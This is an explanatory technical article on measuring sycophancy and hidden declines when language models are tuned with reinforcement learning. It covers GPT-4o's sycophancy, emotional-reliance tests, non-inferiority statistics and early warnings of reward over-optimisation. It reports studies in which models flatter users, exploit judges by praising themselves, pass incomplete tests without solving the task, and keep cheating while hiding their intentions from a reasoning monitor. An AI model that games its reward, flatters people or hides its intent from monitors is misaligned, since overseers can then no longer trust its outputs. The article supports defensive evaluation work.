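Many users disliked GPT-5's manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that people attached to GPT-4o complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying users. In October 2025, it announced plans for a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted it.

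OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question". Internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in responses. A friendly phrase doesn't necessarily make advice less honest, so a useful test has to separate warmth from unjustified agreement. The complaints also show why user approval is still difficult to use as a reward, since people may miss a model for its warmth, its flattery or both, and a vote doesn't distinguish between them.

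### Independent measurements

OpenAI withdrew the April update so quickly that later tests of GPT-4o were generally run on other versions. One way to measure sycophancy is to ask a model for advice on the same decision twice, with the user leaning towards a different option each time. A sycophantic model will support the user both times instead of recommending the same option regardless of what the user prefers.

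*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on 30 tasks with two leanings each. Of these models, 73.5% were less sycophantic than the study's baseline, an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. This suggests that the two OpenAI models were on average somewhat more sycophantic than most, but the baseline doesn't show how much GPT-4o contributed.

The study found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models, including on two other measures: whether a model flattered or criticised the user, and whether it appeared to agree. In the Russian magazine TechInsider, however, Gubailovsky's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that a Stanford team found sycophancy had increased over the years, even though nearly half of the model weaknesses it examined had disappeared. Both findings could be right if sycophancy has grown in conversations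 unlike the decision tasks.

A low sycophancy score can also be misleading, because a model that never changes its answer will resist users who are wrong but also ignore valid corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that commercial and open-weight models that deferred less to users also tended to make less use of good evidence. The comparison included models with system prompts designed to reduce sycophancy and, for the open-weight models, direct changes to their internal activity. A developer who rewarded only a low sycophancy score could therefore end up with a model that ignores valid corrections, and would need to test for this as well.

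### Later tests of emotional reliance

In later system cards, OpenAI put considerable effort into a related problem, the risk that users become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of emotional reliance and of conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran these tests on ChatGPT's updated default model and, retrospectively, on the August version.

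| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance: acceptable responses | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health: acceptable responses | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The tests did not exist when the August version launched, so its low scores could not have influenced that release. Because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, the August scores don't represent ordinary conversations, and some of the improvement was to be expected.

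Fixed prompts can miss problems that develop gradually, such as a chatbot becoming more agreeable as a conversation continues. OpenAI therefore began using simulated users that react to the model's responses over a long exchange before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so a conversation in which one of the model's 40 messages breaks policy still scores 97.5%.

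With this method, GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly lower on emotional reliance than GPT-5.3 Instant, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tests with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that it would investigate the disparity rather than treat the favourable result from real users as final. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

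These tests cover some of the most serious consequences of sycophancy, but they can't replace a direct measure of it. A model could encourage users to rely on friends and family and still tell them that a weak essay is brilliant.

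## Measurements that reveal a hidden decline

OpenAI could have looked for sycophancy before the April release by testing both versions of GPT-4o on the same prompts. Developers can make this comparison for every objective. They run prompts never used in training through the starting model and each saved version of the tuned model (a *checkpoint*), then record every objective's score before any weighting, normalisation or drift penalty.

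### Each objective's score against the starting model

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. As the reward rose, the model's answers grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. But accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points.

Both versions answered the same examples, so their answers can be compared example by example. The trained model got 141 examples wrong that the starting model had got right, and corrected only 4 that the starting model had got wrong. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, uses only these 145 changes. If training had made no difference, about half of the changes would have gone in each direction, and the chance of a split this uneven would be less than 1 in 10^36.

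The decline began between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when accuracy on a set of 84 examples fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. The KL divergence was still only about 0.007, so someone monitoring drift would have had little warning.

Developers need the starting score because quality doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model's score on a difficult medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined as the training score rose to 72%. This drop counts as a hidden decline only if the model's final benchmark score was below its starting score.

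These comparisons miss declines in any quality that isn't tested separately. Developers need to generate and score one set of responses per checkpoint, but they can reuse the starting model's scores as long as the prompts and scoring method stay the same.

### How many responses a test needs

Harmful responses are often rare, so a small test can miss a doubling. To detect a rise from a rate of p₁ to p₂, each model has to give about

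n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, z_β is 0.84. A rise from 2% to 4% therefore takes

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140 responses per model.

If a rate rises from 2% to 4%, the expected counts in 200 responses per model are 4 and 8, a difference that often arises by chance. Detecting smaller increases takes far more data, about 3,820 responses per model for a rise from 2% to 3% and about 23,500 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

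The formula assumes that the two sets of responses are independent. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed if the same ones tend to draw harmful responses from both. In the best case, every prompt that drew a harmful response from the starting model also draws one from the fine-tuned model, as do another 2% of all prompts. A paired test then needs only about 385 prompts. If the two models' harmful responses occur independently, pairing does not reduce the number.

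### Non-inferiority tests

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that a model is as good as before, because the test may have been too small. A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The developer accepts a checkpoint only if there is evidence that an objective has not fallen by more than a stated margin:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the largest decline that would be tolerable.
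2. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change from the starting model.
3. Accept the checkpoint only if the whole interval is within the margin.

Suppose 2.0% of the starting model's responses are harmful and the developer will tolerate a rise of less than one percentage point. The table applies to independent samples of equal size from the two models.

| Checkpoint | Responses per model | Harmful responses | 95% interval for the rise (points) | Decision |
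|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 2.1% | −0.6 to 0.8 | Accept |
| B | 3,000 | 2.6% | −0.2 to 1.4 | Collect more responses |
| C | 3,000 | 4.0% | 1.1 to 2.9 | Reject |
| D | 20,000 | 2.4% | 0.1 to 0.7 | Accept and record the decline |

An ordinary test would show no significant difference for checkpoint B, so a careless developer might release it. Checkpoint D is worse than the starting model, but the decline is small enough to accept as a trade-off.

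A developer with several objectives should require the model to pass a separate test for each. This takes larger samples, because an unchanged model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of five tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

Evaluators should also compare each round's model with the original. If the test allows the rate of harmful responses to rise by up to one percentage point from the previous round, three rounds of training can raise it from 2% to nearly 5% without failing the test.

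### Tails and subgroups

Suppose 95 responses have a cost of −10 and five have a cost of +8. The average is −9.1, far below a limit of 0, but the worst 5% average +8. Counting the responses above zero would also reveal the problem, as it did when Peng and colleagues tested Safe RLHF. A percentile might miss it: the 95th-lowest cost is −10 and the 96th-lowest is +8, so the result depends on exactly where the developer sets the cutoff.

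Tail averages need more data than ordinary averages. In a test with 100 responses, the worst 5% is only five responses, so one unusual response can change the result. Developers also have to calculate the same statistic for the starting model, since its worst responses may have been just as bad.

If a topic makes up 5% of the prompts and its score falls by 20 points, the overall score falls by just one point. Reporting each topic separately reveals the drop but also creates false alarms. With 20 unchanged topics and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Retesting a flagged topic with new prompts can show whether the decline is real.

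*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) measured changes on individual prompts, the smallest possible subgroup. It used one reward model and two AI judges to score responses to 64 prompts during the training of GPT-2-sized models. In one run, the average reward and the main judge's average score both rose between steps 200 and 500, but on nine of the 64 prompts the reward rose while the judge's score fell. In another run, a response about tax software began to recommend implausible products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Its reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10 and the other's from 7 to 4.

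In 3 of 12 training settings, reward and quality diverged in this way on individual prompts but never in the averages. Many of these reversals could be noise. The table shows the changes under the most aggressive training, excluding cases where either score stayed the same.

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If the changes were random and unrelated, each cell would have about 30 cases, which is not far from these counts. Abahana also found repeated reversals on 38 of the 64 prompts, but scattering all 127 reversals at random would produce repeats on about as many prompts. A reversal on one prompt is therefore a reason to read the response, but it doesn't prove a decline.

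### Logs of weights and multipliers

Logging the weights adds almost no overhead and can help explain a decline in the held-out scores. The log should include every objective's unweighted average at each update, its current weight, and whether the weight has reached a cap or a floor. For GRPO, it should also include how much each reward varies within a group of responses.

Hu and colleagues also tracked a *collapse ratio*, the share of response pairs in a group whose advantages are nearly equal. A low ratio isn't necessarily good, because separate normalisation can magnify trivial differences.

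The multiplier λ in Safe RLHF is particularly easy to misread because a low value may mean either that the model is safe or that the cost model is failing to recognise harm. Adding two other measurements distinguishes these explanations.

| λ | Measured average cost | Human check of responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below the limit | Few harmful | The model is safe |
| Low | Below the limit | Many harmful | The cost model misses harm, or very safe responses offset harmful ones |
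| Low | Above the limit | Many harmful | λ is rising too slowly |
| High | Above the limit | Few harmful | The cost model flags harmless responses |
| High | Above the limit | Many harmful | Training has not yet reduced the harm enough |

For the second row, counting the responses with positive costs distinguishes the two explanations. If there are many, the cost model is detecting the harm but the average hides it, whereas if there are few, the cost model is failing to detect it.

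The human check can start small, because even a few dozen responses can expose a badly flawed cost model. If 5% of the responses that the cost model passes are harmful, reading 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 60 doesn't rule out a rate of 2% or 3%, so certifying a good cost model takes a larger sample.

### The angle between gradients

Logs and test scores show what has already happened, whereas gradients can indicate what the next update will do. The cosine of the angle between two objectives' gradients is

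cos θ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖)

In the toy model from the first section, the gradient is (2, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 0) for harmlessness. The cosine of the angle between them is −2/√5, or −0.89, which gives an angle of 153°. When the angle is above 90°, a small step along either gradient alone would make the other objective worse.

A combined step can improve two objectives even when their gradients conflict. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) are 117° apart, but a step along their sum, (0.5, 1), improves the first objective by 0.5 and the second by 0.75. A better warning sign than the angle is the inner product of each objective's gradient with the actual change in the parameters, after the optimiser has rescaled it. If the product is negative, that objective gets worse to first order.

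Noise in the gradient estimates can hide a conflict between objectives. If the developer estimates two gradients from separate batches, and the noise in each estimate has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, the measured cosine will be about a tenth of the true one. A cosine of −0.89 will then look like −0.09. Averaging over many batches helps but takes more computation, since each objective needs its own gradient calculation.

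In reinforcement learning, developers can instead use Lu and Jiang's correlation between an objective's score and the total, which takes less computation because it uses scores they already have. A negative correlation is the warning sign. Both methods cover only the objectives that training measures, and only on the training prompts. Lu and Jiang also saw accuracy fall when the gradients did not strongly conflict, so held-out tests are still needed even when the angle between gradients looks harmless.

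### Judges and people outside training

Developers also need a judge other than the reward model used in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that even an outside judge can miss a decline. They trained Qwen3-4B with rewards from an AI judge and deliberately added a flaw that gave responses a bonus for a superficial habit, such as praising themselves. They then tested the models on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and on Arena-Hard, where another AI judge compares responses.

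| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model trained to praise itself lost eight points on IFBench but had the highest Arena-Hard score of the three. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the models learned to exploit.

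Two judges can also disagree about the direction of a change. In Abahana's experiments, their average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 comparisons between checkpoints, even though the judges used the same instructions. When Abahana ignored changes of less than 0.1 on the 10-point scale, only one disagreement remained. Recording each judge's scores separately preserves these disagreements, which averaging the two judges together would hide.

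A more direct way to check a judge is to change the responses deliberately. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe *evaluator stress tests*, which compare how much the score changes when the formatting is altered and when the content is damaged. If adding headings raises the score more than removing a correct answer lowers it, a rising score may mean only that the model has learned to use headings.

Human ratings can catch mistakes that AI judges share, but they are expensive and noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%. People can also prefer flattery, as the GPT-4o case showed, so raters need specific questions, such as whether the response accepted a false claim.

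### Control runs

The other tests can establish that an objective declined, but not that the balancing rule caused it. For this, developers can repeat the training with one thing changed:

- *Fixed weights.* Set them to the averages from the adaptive run. If the decline disappears, the changes in the weights probably caused it.
- *One objective removed.* If accuracy recovers without the length reward, that reward was probably responsible.
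- *A corrected reward.* If removing a known flaw prevents the decline, the flaw matters more than the weights.

Hu and colleagues tested the components of their method in this way. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a flawed reward, which added a bonus for using particular words, and their runs without the bonus served as a control. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, Qwen3-4B began at 42.8 and reached 47.4 with the ordinary judge, but only 44.4 with the bonus. The model trained with the bonus still improved, so there was no hidden decline, but the flaw reduced its improvement by three points. A comparison with the starting score alone would have concealed that loss.

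Control runs take far more compute than the other checks. A developer with three objectives might need the original run, a fixed-weight run and three runs that each omit one objective. Running each of the five with three random seeds takes 15 training runs. Without repeats, a developer could mistake ordinary variation between seeds for the effect of a weight. Smaller models need less compute, but the results may not carry over to larger ones.

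### Early warnings of reward over-optimisation

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tried to detect *reward over-optimisation* before it did much damage. In reward over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

Abahana trained a statistical model to predict the prompts on which the reward would rise while the judge's score fell at the next checkpoint. The model used only earlier information, such as scores, response length, repetition and drift. Wang, Hao and colleagues instead gave an AI agent the prompts, responses and total rewards from a training run and asked it to find when the model began to exploit the judge. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a rule that stops training after a held-out score falls twice in a row. They also tested a rule that stops training when the training loss levels off.

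| Method | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Abahana's prediction model | 79% of reversals on individual prompts | 83% of its warnings |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues' agent | 6 of 6 runs | Not measured by these runs, which all contained exploitation |
| Step-by-step AI monitors in the same study | 3 of 6 runs | Not measured by these runs |
| Two falls in a held-out score | 99% of simulated runs | 1.5% of healthy runs |
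| Training loss levels off | 38% of simulated runs | 25% of healthy runs |

Abahana's figures imply that the prediction model caught 30 of 38 reversals in the test data but gave about 150 false alarms. Abahana recommends it for choosing which responses to examine, not for certifying a model. The result may overstate the prediction model's accuracy, because the same prompts could appear in both the training and test data.

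The agent's estimates were within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs, and 82 steps late in the sixth. It compared early and late responses, so these results are stronger evidence that it can date a failure from a log than that it can warn of one in advance.

The *EvalStop* results come entirely from a simulator in which the healthy runs kept improving until the end. Real runs often level off. If six checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise, the scores have a 52% chance of falling twice in a row at some point. A developer could reduce these false alarms by requiring each fall to exceed the expected noise.

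Other methods look inside the models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model whose internal representation of a response keeps mainly the information relevant to human preferences. They found that responses exploiting the reward became outliers in this representation, and proposed stopping training when the share of outliers rises. With their example threshold of 1%, about 1% of normal responses would count as outliers by chance if the representations were normally distributed. The method worked well in tests on four language models and 15 datasets, but it requires this type of reward model and can flag responses that are unusual but not bad.

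Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that a model could exploit a reward before it did so often. They trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The share of those tests passed rose to 0.86, while the share of the complete tests passed peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether a given program solved the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and what those tests failed to check. The answers became more accurate before exploitation became common, and more accurate answers predicted more exploitation later. A model could also use its understanding of a test's flaws honestly, so accurate answers are a warning of possible exploitation but not a failure in themselves.

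### When a test becomes a target

A developer who always keeps the checkpoint with the best test score is optimising that score. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that selection, like training, can expose a mismatch between a measure and its target. Coste and colleagues demonstrated this without training the language model. They generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest average score from five reward models. When a quarter of the preference labels used to train those reward models were wrong, choosing from too many responses lowered the chosen responses' scores from a larger "gold" reward model.

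Choosing among checkpoints usually exerts much less pressure. Selecting the best of n responses gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.4 nats for 12,500 responses. By analogy, choosing among 20 checkpoints corresponds to about 2 nats. The pressure grows when developers repeat the choice across many runs and settings.

Selecting the checkpoint with the best score can mislead developers even when there are only 20 to choose from. If all 20 are equally good, the best measured score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. The same problem affects non-inferiority tests. If all 20 are just bad enough to fail, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Developers can correct for this by choosing a checkpoint first and then testing it once on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

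That solution works only once, because the developer may use the result to adjust the next training run. *Rotating tests* replace the prompts regularly. The new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the starting model has to answer them too for comparison. They may also miss the same failures as the old prompts, especially if the same people write both.

*Held-back judges* score only the final candidates. They help most when they make different mistakes from the judge used in training, but the self-praise experiment shows that this is hard to guarantee. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem by itself. Coste and colleagues' five reward models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Selecting by the lowest of the five scores prevented the over-optimisation that occurred when selecting by their average, but it would not help with an error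 that all five shared.

Adding a successful monitor to the training reward is riskier still. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used an AI monitor to detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. The monitor worked better than one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers added it to the training reward, some models learned to keep cheating while hiding their intentions. Keeping the monitor out of the reward avoids directly training models to hide their intentions, although developers still create some pressure to do so whenever they discard the models it flags.

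### Which measurement exposes each case

In the table, "observed" means the study made the measurement and it revealed the problem. "Inferred" means the problem follows from a calculation or the available evidence, but nobody published the measurement that would confirm it.

| Case | First measurement that would expose it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting, example with two losses | Each unweighted loss, compared with its starting value | Inferred |
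| Yuan and colleagues' three maths rewards | Accuracy by itself | Observed |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues' model trained only on harmlessness | Helpfulness, compared with the starting model | Observed |
| Safe RLHF, example of a swinging multiplier | Cost of the saved checkpoint on new prompts | Inferred |
| Liang and colleagues' Safe RLHF models | Refusals of harmless questions before and after training | Inferred |
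| Peng and colleagues' tests of average harm limits | Share of responses with a positive cost | Observed |
| Pandit and colleagues' tests of the cost model | Human safety labels | Observed |
| Moskovitz and colleagues' dialogue rewards | Quality measures that training did not use | Observed |
| Tan and colleagues' extra safety data | Benchmark scores, compared with the starting model | Observed |
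| Ichihara and colleagues' translations | Accuracy by itself, plus a check of the output language | Observed |
| Liu and colleagues' length limit | Accuracy on each set of maths problems | Observed |
| Li, Woo and colleagues' fast programs | Share of problems solved | Observed |
| Wang's household agents | Task success, compared with a run without the prediction reward | Observed |
| Repeated rounds of Safe RLHF | Divergence from the original model | Inferred |
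| Maths training in *Unforgotten Safety* | Attack success rate before and after training | Observed |
| Kwa and colleagues' rare, extreme rewards | Histogram of individual rewards | Inferred |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy scores for both versions | Inferred |
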